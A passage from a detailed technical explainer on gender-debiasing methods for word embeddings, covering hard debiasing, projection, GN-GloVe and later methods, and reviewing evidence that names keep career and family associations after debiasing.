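with the plus sign for the female word. The square root gives each vector a length of 1. A neutral word has no component along *g*, so its inner product with either vector is simply its inner product with *ν*. *Babysit* is now exactly as close to *grandmother* as to *grandfather*, and it can still be closer to both of them than to *gal* and *guy*.

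Equalizing often makes gendered words more gendered. In Responsibly's run, the gender score of *king* went from −0.15 to −0.43, *queen* from 0.35 to 0.43, and *men* from −0.06 to −0.37. This happens because averaging two different vectors produces a shorter one, and the formula adds the missing length along *g*.

The step also erases some useful distinctions. Legislators can grandfather a regulation, but nobody grandmothers one. For applications where this matters, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed soft debiasing, which looks for a single linear transformation *T* of the whole embedding:

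$$\min_T\;\bigl\|(TW)^{\top}(TW)-W^{\top}W\bigr\|_F^2+\lambda\,\bigl\|(TN)^{\top}(Tg)\bigr\|_F^2$$

Here *W* contains the vectors of all the words, *N* contains those of the neutral words, and each term is a sum of squares. The first term keeps the inner products between words close to their original values, while the second shrinks the neutral words' components along *g*. A larger *λ* puts more weight on removing gender, and as *λ* grows, the result approaches that of the neutralize step. With *λ* = 0.2, the value in the article, soft debiasing removed less gender bias than hard debiasing.

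### The evidence for hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the result with analogies. Their program searched for pairs of fairly similar words whose vector difference points in nearly the same direction as *she* minus *he*, such as *sewing* and *carpentry*. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged whether each of the top 150 pairs reflected a gender stereotype. The number of pairs that a majority judged stereotypical fell from 29 (19%) before debiasing to 9 (6%) after hard debiasing. If five-to-five ties in the appendix's vote counts are included, the number falls from 38 to 13, a similar proportion.

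Much of this improvement was inevitable. After hard debiasing, the difference between *she* and *he* lies exactly along *g*, while the difference between any two neutral words is at right angles to it. The search can therefore return a pair only if at least one of its words kept its gender part. *Nurse* and *surgeon*, a stereotyped pair before debiasing, are both neutral words, so they could not have appeared afterwards, however many other associations *nurse* kept. This also explains odd pairs such as *elephant* and *lion*, since *lion* is on the list of gendered words.

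The 19% figure is also flawed, because the search has to return two different words. Responsibly's demonstration, which cites a critique by Malvina Nissim and colleagues, shows the effect with *volleyball* and *football*. Subtracting *she* from *volleyball* and adding *he* gives a vector closest to *volleyball* itself, with a cosine of 0.68, followed by *football* at 0.59. Standard analogy software excludes words that were in the question, so it returns *football*. Some of the original stereotypes may therefore result from the rule against repeating a word.

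Direct bias isn't an independent test either, because it measures the component that the method deletes. In an example from Responsibly's documentation, debiasing reduces direct bias from 0.073 to about two billionths.

The benchmark results are better evidence, but they address a different question, whether the vectors are still useful. Two benchmarks compare cosines with people's ratings of how similar words are, and a third uses ordinary analogies. With the reduced vocabulary of the main experiments, the two similarity scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, while the analogy score stayed at 57.0. With the full vocabulary, the similarity scores went from 76.1 to 76.5 and from 70.0 to 69.7, and the analogy score stayed at 71.2. The method removes only one direction out of 300, so such small changes are plausible, and it would be surprising if it had removed everything related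 to gender in the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked indirect bias, the links between neutral words that arise from gender, only by looking at an example.

### What happened to the names

The main experiments involved hardly any names. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding and discarded those with capital letters, digits or punctuation, which left 26,377. Because the embedding preserves capitalization, this removed nearly all names. Mary and John must have remained, because they appear as a pair in the analogies generated before debiasing, and nine of the ten workers considered the pair appropriate. The pair is missing from the analogies generated after debiasing, as expected if the method had neutralized both names.

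The full vocabulary has 3 million entries, too many to sort by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to choose 218 gendered words, trained a linear classifier on them, and used it to find more. This produced a list of 6,449 gender-specific words that would keep their gender part, and they treated all other words as neutral. The classifier was not very reliable, with an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63 in cross-validation.

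The released code, *Debiaswe* on GitHub, includes a list of 1,441 gender-specific words, fewer than a quarter of the number in the article. WEFE's *Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, a guide to a Python library for measuring and reducing bias, prints this list along with the ten defining pairs and 52 pairs to equalize. None of the sixteen names in the career and family test is on the list as a single word, so by the article's rule all sixteen lose their gender part. Mary and John, which appear only as a defining pair, lose theirs too.

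The list exempts an odd set of names. Because the embedding stores common phrases as single entries, *Joan_Crawford*, *Ethel_Kennedy* and *Britt_Ekland* are exempt, while *Joan* by itself is treated as neutral. The list also exempts *Effie* and *Evelynn*, as well as the phrases *rat_terriers* and *vacuum_cleaner_salesman*.

Two later programs, Responsibly and WEFE, differ in how they handle the names *Mary* and *John*. Responsibly adds the defining pairs to both the exempt words and the pairs to equalize, so the two names keep a gender component and end up symmetrical. WEFE's example exempts only the words on the released list, so it neutralizes both names. Responsibly neutralizes 2,997,983 of the 3 million entries, so the two programs treat most names alike. But two researchers who both report using hard debiasing may have different vectors for *Mary*.

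Keeping or removing a name's component along the gender direction *g* makes little difference to the career and family test. The career and family words are neutral, so debiasing removes their components along *g*, and the name's component then adds nothing to its inner products with them. Removing the name's component too only rescales its cosines with these words. Any remaining association comes from the other 299 dimensions.

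The toy vectors for Amy and John show how this can happen. Amy's vector was (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), John's was (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707), and suppose that *g* runs along the first number. After projection and rescaling, the vectors are:

| Word | Vector after projection |
|---|---|
| Amy | (0, 0.58, 0.82) |
| John | (0, −0.58, 0.82) |
| family | (0, 0.33, 0.94) |
| career | (0, −0.33, 0.94) |

Amy's association with *family* over *career* falls from 0.70 to 0.38, and John's goes from −0.70 to −0.38. Neither reaches zero, because the second number in each vector still separates the names the same way it separates the two attribute words. The effect size stays at 2, as it must with one name on each side.

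WEFE's guide includes a small test of hard debiasing on a reduced version of word2vec. For gendered words such as *he* and *she*, debiasing lowered the WEAT score (the raw difference, not divided by the standard deviation) on career and family from 0.463 to 0.047. For the sixteen names, tested with pleasant and unpleasant words, the score fell only from 0.074 to 0.055. The two tests use different attribute words, so the two drops are not directly comparable. Still, the result fits the method's design, because the released pairs to equalize include most of those gendered words and none of the names.

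### Projecting every word, and using names to find the direction

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, simplified the method by dropping the exemptions and the equalize step. Their linear projection applies one formula to the whole vocabulary, including *he* and *she*:

$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

If the gender direction is removed from every word's vector, nobody has to decide which words are neutral. The drawback is that *queen* loses its gender component along with *nurse*, although *queen* and *king* still differ in other ways.

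Dev and Phillips also noticed that many of the words with the most extreme gender scores were names, including Jessica and Adriana, so they tried to find the direction from names alone. *Mary* is not the opposite of *John* in the way that *she* is the opposite of *he*, and any pairing of names is arbitrary. They therefore averaged ten women's names to get *s* and ten men's names to get *m*, and used the difference:

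$$g_{\text{names}}=\frac{s-m}{\|s-m\|}$$

The women's names were Mary, Victoria, Carolina, Maria, Anne, Kelly, Marie, Anna, Sarah and Jane. The men's names were John, William, George, Liam, Andrew, Michael, Louis, Tony, Scott and Jackson. *Homemaker* scores as more female on this direction, and *policeman* as more male. Researchers can use the same method for groups that have typical names but no word pairs like *she* and *he*, including racial groups.

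In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, the name-based direction had a cosine of 0.809 with the direction from word pairs, an angle of 36 degrees. Two unrelated directions in 300 dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart, so these two have a lot in common. But about a third of the squared length of the name-based direction is perpendicular to the word-pair direction. Some of that third may be gender information that names carry and pronouns do not, and some probably comes from the choice of names. Dev and Phillips tried to avoid ambiguous names, but Carolina and Victoria are also places, Scott and Jackson are common surnames, and both women and men are called Kelly.

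They compared the methods on several tests. One ranks occupations by closeness to the average of some female words, then to the average of some male words, and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same for both genders. A second version uses names instead of gendered words. Another test uses analogies such as "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" and counts how often the answer is a plural or synonym of the same occupation.

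| Measure | Original | Hard debiasing | Projection, word pairs | Projection, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family (*d*) | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| Occupation rankings, gendered words | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| Occupation rankings, names | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Analogies that keep the occupation | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.283 | 0.291 |
| Word similarity benchmark (WordSim-353) | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
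| Google analogy benchmark | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

The two rankings closest to 1 were almost certain to come out that way. Projecting out the difference between two averages of names makes those averages identical, so every occupation is then equally close to both. The results are more informative when the direction comes from one kind of word and the test uses the other. Those results improved to 0.935 and 0.943, still short of 1.

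The WEAT effect size improved much less, falling from 1.623 to 1.219. By the population formula, gender accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the words' associations before debiasing and more than a third afterward. The lower score is well above the level needed for statistical significance, so a researcher who ran the test on the debiased vectors would still report a gender bias.

It is unclear which words produced these scores. The main text of Dev and Phillips mentions gendered words, while the supplement lists both gendered words and the sixteen names. The names seem more likely. Equalizing the released pairs gives seven of the eight male words on the gendered list exactly the same association as a female counterpart, so *d* cannot exceed about 0.7. The gendered words therefore could not have produced the score of 1.221 after hard debiasing, unless the implementation differed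 from the original.

Dev and Phillips's implementation of hard debiasing may have differed from the original. Their formula for the equalize step differs from the published one, and they found that hard debiasing lowered the word similarity score by 0.1, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had found almost no change. Hard debiasing and linear projection treat nearly all words alike, so it is hard to see why one would do so much more damage than the other. The claim that linear projection preserves the embedding better therefore needs to be replicated with the original code.

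### How far the names moved

Because *d* is a ratio, a score of 1.219 does not measure how much of the original difference between the names remains. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, measured that difference directly, using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. They computed a gender direction from each of five pairs of pronouns and chose the one from *himself* and *herself* because removing it brought a separate set of gendered pairs closest together. They then removed that direction from every word's vector by projection and measured how close the names were to work words and family words from LIWC, a dictionary of word categories that psychologists use.

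The gap between the average man's name and the average woman's name shrank by 37.5% for the sixteen names in the career and family test. It shrank by 66% for a much longer list of baby names, but that gap was already small. Sutton and colleagues also compared the names' closeness to words for positive and negative emotions. On that measure, the gap shrank by 27% for the sixteen names and 40% for the longer list.

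Projection changed the gender associations of occupations more than those of names. Before projection, the gender associations of 62 occupations correlated at 0.57 with the proportion of men working in them in the United Kingdom. Afterwards the correlation was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Occupations probably changed more because the occupation test compares each job with words such as *he* and *she*, which differ mostly along the direction that the projection removes. The name test instead compares names with words about work and family, which can resemble women's or men's names in many other ways.

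### Confining gender to one coordinate

Projection repairs an embedding after training. GN-GloVe, which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), changes the training instead. It reserves one coordinate of every vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the others. To do this, it adds two terms to the quantity that ordinary GloVe minimizes:

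$$J=J_{\text{GloVe}}+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

The term *J*<sub>D</sub> pushes the reserved coordinate in opposite directions for words that are male or female by definition. In one version, it pulls *father* towards 1 and *mother* towards −1. The term *J*<sub>E</sub> applies to the remaining coordinates. During training, the program averages the differences between paired male and female words in those coordinates to get a direction *v*, and penalizes each neutral word by the square of its component along *v*:

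$$J_E=\sum_{w\in N}\bigl(v\cdot w_a\bigr)^2$$

where *w*<sub>a</sub> is the vector without its reserved coordinate. Someone who wants neutral vectors can delete the reserved coordinate, while someone whose program has to tell *king* from *queen* can keep it.

GN-GloVe is more flexible than hard debiasing, which permanently discards the gender part of neutral words. But it also assumes that a direction estimated from pairs of gendered words captures gender. Its penalty discourages a component along that direction but doesn't prevent women's names from resembling one another in the rest of their vectors.

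### What projection is guaranteed to do

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection removes bias completely if an unbiased word is defined as one with equal co-occurrence entries for both words in a pair. For any set of word pairs, the method subtracts from every vector its projection on the space spanned by the differences between the two words' vectors in each pair. In the co-occurrence table implied by the new vectors, every word is then unbiased with respect to every pair in the set. Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to training the embedding on an unbiased corpus.

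The core of the proof is short. The difference *x* − *y* between two paired words lies inside *B*, so nothing remains of it after the projection. For any word *w*, it follows that

$$w'\cdot x'-w'\cdot y'=w'\cdot(x'-y')=0$$

The guarantee holds because *she* and *he* now have the same vector, and no word can be closer to one than to the other.

In practice, debiasing methods remove less than the theorem requires. Ten gender pairs can span ten dimensions, and hard debiasing removes only the main one. In a 2015 blog post that Bolukbasi and colleagues cite, Benjamin Schmidt came closer to the theorem by removing a separate dimension for each gender pair. Removing only one direction leaves *she* and *he* close together but not identical, so a word can still be closer to one than the other unless the equalize step corrects it.

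Even the full projection guarantees nothing about words outside the pairs. It covers Amy and John if someone includes them as a pair, but not Amy and Paul. Adding more pairs of names would soon become destructive, because each independent pair removes another dimension. With 300 such pairs, every word in a 300-dimensional embedding would have a vector of zeros. Averaging the names, as Dev and Phillips did, removes only one dimension, but it equalizes only the averages of the twenty names on their lists. Only two of those names, John and Sarah, are among the sixteen in the career and family test, so the averages of the other women's and men's names can still differ.

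## Why gender associations survive, and the experiments that recovered them

Hard debiasing makes *nurse* exactly as close to *she* as to *he*, but it doesn't control how close *nurse* is to *receptionist*, or *Amy* to *family*. Words can resemble each other along any of an embedding's 300 dimensions, and the method removes only one. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that after debiasing, simple programs could still sort the most strongly gendered words into male and female groups with 86% to 97% accuracy.

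### What projection leaves in place

Any vector *w* is the sum of a part along the gender direction *g* and a remainder, $w_\perp$, at right angles to it. The inner product of two words splits in the same way:

$$w\cdot v=(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)+w_\perp\cdot v_\perp$$

Projection sets the first term to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The first term is usually small. The occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied had an average cosine of 0.08 with *g*, so for two typical occupations it is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. Even for two strongly gendered words, with cosines of 0.3, it is only 0.09. If their original similarity was 0.50, projection reduces it to 0.41, and rescaling both vectors to length 1 raises it to 0.45. Most words therefore keep most of their neighbours.

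The toy vectors show how a test with pronouns and a test with names can give different results. If *she* is (1, 0, 0) and *he* is (−1, 0, 0), the gender direction runs along the first number. *Family*, at (0.4, 0.3, 0.866), has an inner product of 0.4 with *she* and −0.4 with *he*, so it leans towards *she* by 0.8. Projection deletes the first number, which reduces this lean to 0. But only 0.40 of Amy's 0.70 lean towards *family* over *career* came from the first number, so projection left 0.30, or 0.38 after rescaling.

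By the pronoun test, the bias has gone. By the name test, about half of it remains, and the effect size is still 2.

The same arithmetic applies to full lists of names. If every vector has length 1, the gap between the two groups' mean associations is a single inner product:

$$(\bar x-\bar y)\cdot(\bar a-\bar b)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average vectors of the women's and men's names, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are those of the family and career words. In the toy example, the product is (1, 1, 0) · (0.8, 0.6, 0) = 1.40. Removing *g* closes the gap only if the two differences have a dot product of zero in the remaining dimensions. There is little reason to expect that, because women's and men's names differ in many of the words that appear near them, not only in pronouns.

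*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) describes this pattern in the static embeddings GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The experiments compare removing principal components one at a time with removing several together. Direct bias lay mostly in the first component, while the associations that WEAT measures were spread over many dimensions. Removing more components also distorted the embedding more, so an engineer cannot simply keep removing them until the associations disappear.

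### Indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen part of the problem in 2016. They used the term indirect bias for an association between two seemingly neutral words that arises from a gender link they share. For example, they ranked occupations along the line between *softball* and *football*. The five nearest the *softball* end were *pitcher*, which is related to the sport, and *bookkeeper*, *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*, which have little to do with it.

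To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they compared it with the similarity that remains after removing *g* and rescaling:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

For the pair of words whose similarity fell from 0.50 to 0.45, *β* is about 10%. For *softball*, it was 67% with *receptionist*, 35% with *waitress*, 29% with *registered nurse* and 20% with *bookkeeper*. It was −1% with *pitcher*, so removing *g* made those two words very slightly more similar. At the other end of the line, *football* had a *β* of 31% with *businessman* but only 2% with *footballer*.

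After hard debiasing, the five occupations nearest *softball* were *pitcher*, *infielder*, *major leaguer*, *bookkeeper* and *investigator*. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the changes "promising qualitative improvements" but noted that there is no ground truth for indirect bias to check them against. The list is better, but *bookkeeper* only dropped from second place to fourth. Either bookkeepers and softball are connected in the news for some reason other than gender, or gender also links them through dimensions other than the gender direction *g*.

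The score cannot settle this, because it counts only the similarity due to *g*. After hard debiasing, *β* is zero for every pair of neutral words, whatever made them similar. It measures how much indirect bias a projection removes, but not how much is left. Gonen and Goldberg objected that the 2016 article neither measured the extent of indirect bias before and after debiasing nor offered a way to deal with it, and they set out to measure what was left.

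### Recovering gender from the debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg compared the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, which tries to confine gender to one coordinate during training, each with ordinary vectors learned from the same text. In the experiments on individual words, they labelled each word male or female by its projection on the difference between *he* and *she* in the ordinary vectors. They excluded the words each method lists as gendered, such as *mother*, which left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe.

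The first experiment divided the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearer of two group averages, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. It does not use the gender labels, so if the vectors held no trace of gender, the groups should match the labels for about half the words.

In another experiment, Gonen and Goldberg tested whether a classifier could learn to recognize the labels. They trained a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, using 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words, and tested it on the other 4,000.

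Gonen and Goldberg also examined each word's nearest neighbours. After debiasing, *nurse* may be no closer to *she* than to *he* but still lie near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which were all closer to *she* before debiasing. For each word, they calculated the share of its nearest neighbours that were originally closer to *he*, and correlated that share with the word's own original projection onto the gender direction. They repeated this for a list of occupations.

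| Experiment | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Hard debiasing raised the classifier's error rate from 1.75% to 11.12%, and GN-GloVe raised it from 1.35% to 3.47%. But the classifier still performed far better than chance in both cases.

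The experiments on hard debiasing involved almost no names, because Gonen and Goldberg followed the earlier practice of dropping words with capital letters. They tested names separately, using the full vocabulary and three of the association tests by Caliskan and colleagues. The original versions of the mathematics and science tests used words such as *girl* and *brother*. Since debiasing handles those words well, they substituted the sixteen names from the career and family test. These are the p-values after debiasing:

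| Words compared with the names | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

Sixteen words can be divided in 12,870 ways, so a p-value of 0.00016 corresponds to two divisions and 0.0467 to about 600. All six results are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the science result for hard debiasing is only narrowly below it and would not be significant after a standard correction for running three tests.

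Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the two methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it". They argued that the main danger comes from similarities among words with the same gender association, rather than from analogies or links to *he* and *she*. For example, a program that screens résumés could learn from past decisions to favor certain male-leaning words, then extend that pattern to other male-leaning words with similar vectors. They did not build such a program, and they trained their classifier on gender labels, an advantage that a hiring tool would lack. The experiment shows that the information is available, but how much of it a program with another task would use remains an open question.

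### What the recovered groups consist of

The clustering experiment used the words that had been most gendered before debiasing, about 4% of the hard-debiased vocabulary. The highest-scoring female words were *petite*, *mums*, *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *sassy*, and the highest-scoring male words were *rookie*, *burly*, *hero*, *training_camp* and *journeyman*. *Mums* is female by definition and counted as neutral only because the method's lists of gendered words had missed it. A debiasing method shouldn't separate it from *breastfeeding*.

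Many of the other words belong to recognizable subjects. The male list also included *teammates* and *knee_surgery*, and the female list included *watercolors*, *sew* and *diets*. K-means may have separated sport from clothes, crafts and family life, in which case the result might have little to do with gender itself. If someone took the 500 words at each end of a line from *cooking* to *banking* and deleted that line, the two groups would probably still separate, because words about cooking resemble one another in many other ways. Gonen and Goldberg reported no comparison of this kind.

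This objection changes what the clusters mean, but they can still cause harm. A hiring program can use sports vocabulary as a proxy for sex even if the words are about sport. The objection is stronger against the claim that debiasing failed, because a method that removed every such difference would also remove information about topics such as sport.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about *mathematician* and *geometry*. Both words lean male in the embedding, but they are similar because mathematicians study geometry. The neighbour correlations do not distinguish such pairs from pairs linked by gender, such as *receptionist* and *softball*. *Nurse* and *caregiver* are probably close both because the jobs involve similar work and because women do most of it, and no formula applied to the vectors alone can determine how much each reason contributes.

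A fairer test would use words labelled independently of the vectors. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, clustered 91 occupations that crowd workers had judged stereotypically male or female. Accuracy was 58.0% before debiasing and 58.3% after hard debiasing. Random grouping would score about 54%, because the scoring uses whichever matching of groups to genders gives the higher accuracy, so there was almost nothing for debiasing to remove. This suggests that the near-perfect clusters in the earlier result depend partly on choosing the most extreme words. It does not refute that result, because the vectors came from a small corpus and may have been poor.

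Dutch embeddings gave mixed evidence on the same question. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports clustering accuracy for 500 female and 500 male words in four embeddings. Accuracy was at least 99.9% both before and after hard debiasing in three of them, and went from 61.1% to 60.5% in the fourth. Hard debiasing had practically no effect on clustering in any of the four, but the fourth lacked strong clusters even before debiasing, although the words were chosen for their original bias.

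The occupation experiment is the most persuasive of those on individual words, because Gonen and Goldberg did not choose the occupations for having extreme gender associations. After hard debiasing, an occupation's original projection on the gender direction still explained about 37% of the variation in how many male-leaning neighbours it had, compared with 56% before. Some of that is ordinary similarity between jobs, but an applicant's occupation is the kind of information a hiring program would use.

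Ethayarajh and colleagues accepted the clustering result and suggested that it may occur because their guarantee that projection removes bias covers only the chosen word pairs. A word made neutral between *woman* and *man* can still be more strongly associated with *policewoman* than with *policeman*, or the reverse.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg accept that hard debiasing perfectly removes the gender direction from neutral words, but they dispute that this direction defines bias. They argue that it is a good indicator of bias, and that removing it leaves most of the bias in place.

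### How strongly the names still differ

The objection about word selection does not apply to the name tests, because Caliskan and colleagues had fixed the lists in advance. But Gonen and Goldberg gave p-values without effect sizes, and only for the debiased vectors, so their results show that an association remained but not how much it had fallen.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) supplied the missing figures in *Double-Hard Debias*. They treated the names as the attribute words, so their *d* describes how consistently the career words differ from the family words in their closeness to men's and women's names. This choice doesn't change the gap between the groups, but the standard deviation is taken across the career and family words instead of the names, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of Caliskan and colleagues. For the GloVe vectors, whose vocabulary has no capital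 letters, they replaced *bill* with *tom*.

| Vectors | Career and family (*d*) | Mathematics and arts (*d*) | Science and arts (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| word2vec, hard debiasing | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| GloVe | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GN-GloVe | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 |

The career and family association barely weakened on this measure, which supports Gonen and Goldberg. In GloVe, hard debiasing reduced the associations with mathematics and science almost to zero, but in word2vec it roughly halved the science association and left most of the mathematics association. The claim that hard debiasing hides the gender associations of names is therefore well supported for career and family, but for mathematics and science the support depends on the embedding.

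GN-GloVe did worse than its p-values alone suggest, as a comparison with ordinary GloVe vectors shows. In the ordinary vectors, the association between the names and mathematics was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but in GN-GloVe it was more than twice as strong and clearly significant. The new training method may therefore have created some of the association that Gonen and Goldberg described as left over.

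*Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports a lower career and family score for GN-GloVe than Wang and colleagues found: 0.753, with a p-value of 0.074. The two studies' scores for ordinary and hard-debiased GloVe are close (1.905 and 1.688 in Ding, Yu and colleagues), so the disagreement is specific to GN-GloVe. Gonen and Goldberg's p-value of 0.000077 fits the higher score from Wang and colleagues.

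None of these scores measures how far the vectors moved. Sutton and colleagues found a 37.5% reduction for the same sixteen names in a different GloVe embedding, so the names here probably moved closer together but still fell into two groups almost as consistently as before.

### Methods aimed at the clusters

Several teams tried to eliminate the clustering. Wang and colleagues suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction, so they retrained GloVe after doubling the number of sentences that contain *boy*. The difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*. Frequency does affect the direction, but the change is modest given that the word's frequency doubled, and the experiment does not show that frequency causes the clusters.

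Double-Hard Debias removes one extra direction before applying hard debiasing. Earlier research had found that the directions along which an embedding varies most partly encode how common words are. The method tests each of these directions in turn by removing it, applying hard debiasing, clustering the 500 most male and 500 most female words, and recording how accurately the clusters separate the two groups. It then removes the direction that gave the lowest accuracy, which was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

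Clustering accuracy fell from 62.1% with ordinary hard debiasing to 55.5% in GloVe, and from 74.3% to 52.3% in word2vec. These low scores are weak evidence that gender information has gone, because the program chose the direction by minimizing the same score on the same kind of words. The names provide a more independent check, and the extra step barely changed their career and family score, which went from 1.55 to 1.53 in GloVe and from 1.80 to 1.73 in word2vec.

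Clustering accuracy after hard debiasing also depends heavily on how the test is run. For word2vec, Gonen and Goldberg found 92.5%, while Wang and colleagues found 74.3%. For GloVe, Ding and colleagues found 80.5%, while Wang and colleagues found 62.1%. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to length 1. A drop of a few points between articles therefore means little.

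RAN-Debias, which Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, introduced, works on the neighbours directly. The name stands for repulsion, attraction and neutralization. For each word, the program searches for a new vector that minimizes a weighted sum:

$$F=\tfrac{1}{8}F_r+\tfrac{6}{8}F_a+\tfrac{1}{8}F_n$$

The repulsion term *F*<sub>r</sub> is the average absolute cosine between the word and those of its 100 nearest neighbours for which *β* exceeds 0.05. The attraction term *F*<sub>a</sub> protects the word's meaning by growing as the new vector turns away from the original. The neutralization term *F*<sub>n</sub> is the word's absolute cosine with the gender direction. The attraction term has three times the combined weight of the other two.

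Kumar and colleagues measured success with their own score, roughly the average share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours whose *β* with it exceeds a threshold. They always calculated *β* from the original vectors, because it is automatically zero after projection. At a threshold of 0.03, the score was 0.115 for ordinary GloVe, 0.069 after hard debiasing, 0.142 for GN-GloVe and 0.040 after RAN-Debias. Part of RAN-Debias's improvement comes from its design, since it pushes away the high-*β* neighbours that the score counts.

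*Mother* was the 27th nearest neighbour of *nurse* in ordinary GloVe, the 71st after hard debiasing and the 144th after RAN-Debias. *Housekeeper* fell from 29th to 54th and 152nd respectively. *Midwife*, which is related to *nurse* by more than gender, stayed second after RAN-Debias. Among the neighbours of *captain*, the name *James* fell from 20th to 22nd after hard debiasing and to 75th after RAN-Debias.

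RAN-Debias does not alter the vector of *James*, however. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left names unchanged, along with pronouns and words such as *beard*, because they considered the gender information in names important. An occupation can move away from a name, but the distance between two names does not change. Repulsion also applies only to a word's 100 nearest neighbours, so it pushes *family* and *Amy* apart only if *Amy* is among the 100 words nearest to *family*. Kumar and colleagues did not report a WEAT with names or a clustering result. When Yarrabelly and colleagues applied the method to their 91 occupations, clustering accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 58.0% for ordinary vectors, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

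Both methods scored well on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a program must decide which person a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, accuracy was about 30 points higher when the correct answer fitted a gender stereotype than when it did not. Double-Hard Debias reduced this gap to 7.7 points and RAN-Debias to 0.4. These results concern how a system uses the vectors, so they do not show whether the names have lost their associations.

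Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, tested two explanations for the surviving clusters. One is that earlier methods removed the wrong direction. To test this, Du and Joseph took the 1,000 words nearest to *he* and the 1,000 nearest to *she*, found the direction along which these words vary most, and removed that direction instead. Clustering accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, but a classifier with curved boundaries still identified the gender of 80% of the test words.

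This result reveals a limitation of k-means, which mostly divides words along the direction that separates them most. Removing that one direction can therefore lower the clustering score to chance while much of the gender information remains. A low clustering score, like a low WEAT score, can result from a debiasing method that happens to target what the test measures.

The other explanation is that gender follows curved patterns, which no straight direction can capture. Du and Joseph therefore applied a technique that flattens these patterns before removing the gender direction. The classifier's accuracy dropped to 51.8%, and clustering accuracy was 55.6%. By the standards of *Lipstick on a Pig*, this is the most successful of the methods. However, a program that judged whether film reviews were positive became less accurate, falling from 80.9% with ordinary vectors to 68.5% with the debiased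 ones, although scores on word similarity benchmarks improved on average.

Ding and colleagues' method, P-DeSIP, uses regression to estimate how much of a word's vector depends on gendered pairs such as *he* and *she* or *bride* and *bridegroom*, then adjusts the vector to remove the unwanted part. It reduced the career and family score from 1.905 to 1.459 and the science and arts score from 0.987 to 0.019.

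The table compares four methods on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The last column gives the p-value for the career and family test with names:

| Method | Clustering accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Names, career and family (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | not reported | 0.0002 |
| P-DeSIP | 79.1% | 85.5% | 0.001 |
| Cluster-Debias | 53% | 80% | below 0.0001 |
| Cluster-Debias after flattening | 55.6% | 51.8% | 0.00015 |

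The names kept a statistically significant association with career and family under all four methods, including the one that left the classifier barely better than guessing. The studies used slightly different word selections and implementations, so small differences between rows are unreliable. But the last column does not follow the pattern of the others, so the way words such as *rookie* and *petite* cluster after debiasing is evidently a poor guide to whether names such as *John* and *Amy* keep their gender associations.

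Yarrabelly and colleagues proposed the reverse, that names help form the clusters. On this view, *nanny* and *hairdresser* are close because women's names appear near both. To test this, they replaced common names in the training text with a single placeholder and trained new vectors. Clustering accuracy for the 91 occupations was 58.4%, compared with 59.7% when they instead merged gendered pairs such as *he* and *she* into one word. They took this as a sign that names carry more bias than gendered words, but the difference is well within the variation between runs, and neither change lowered accuracy below the ordinary vectors' 58.0%.

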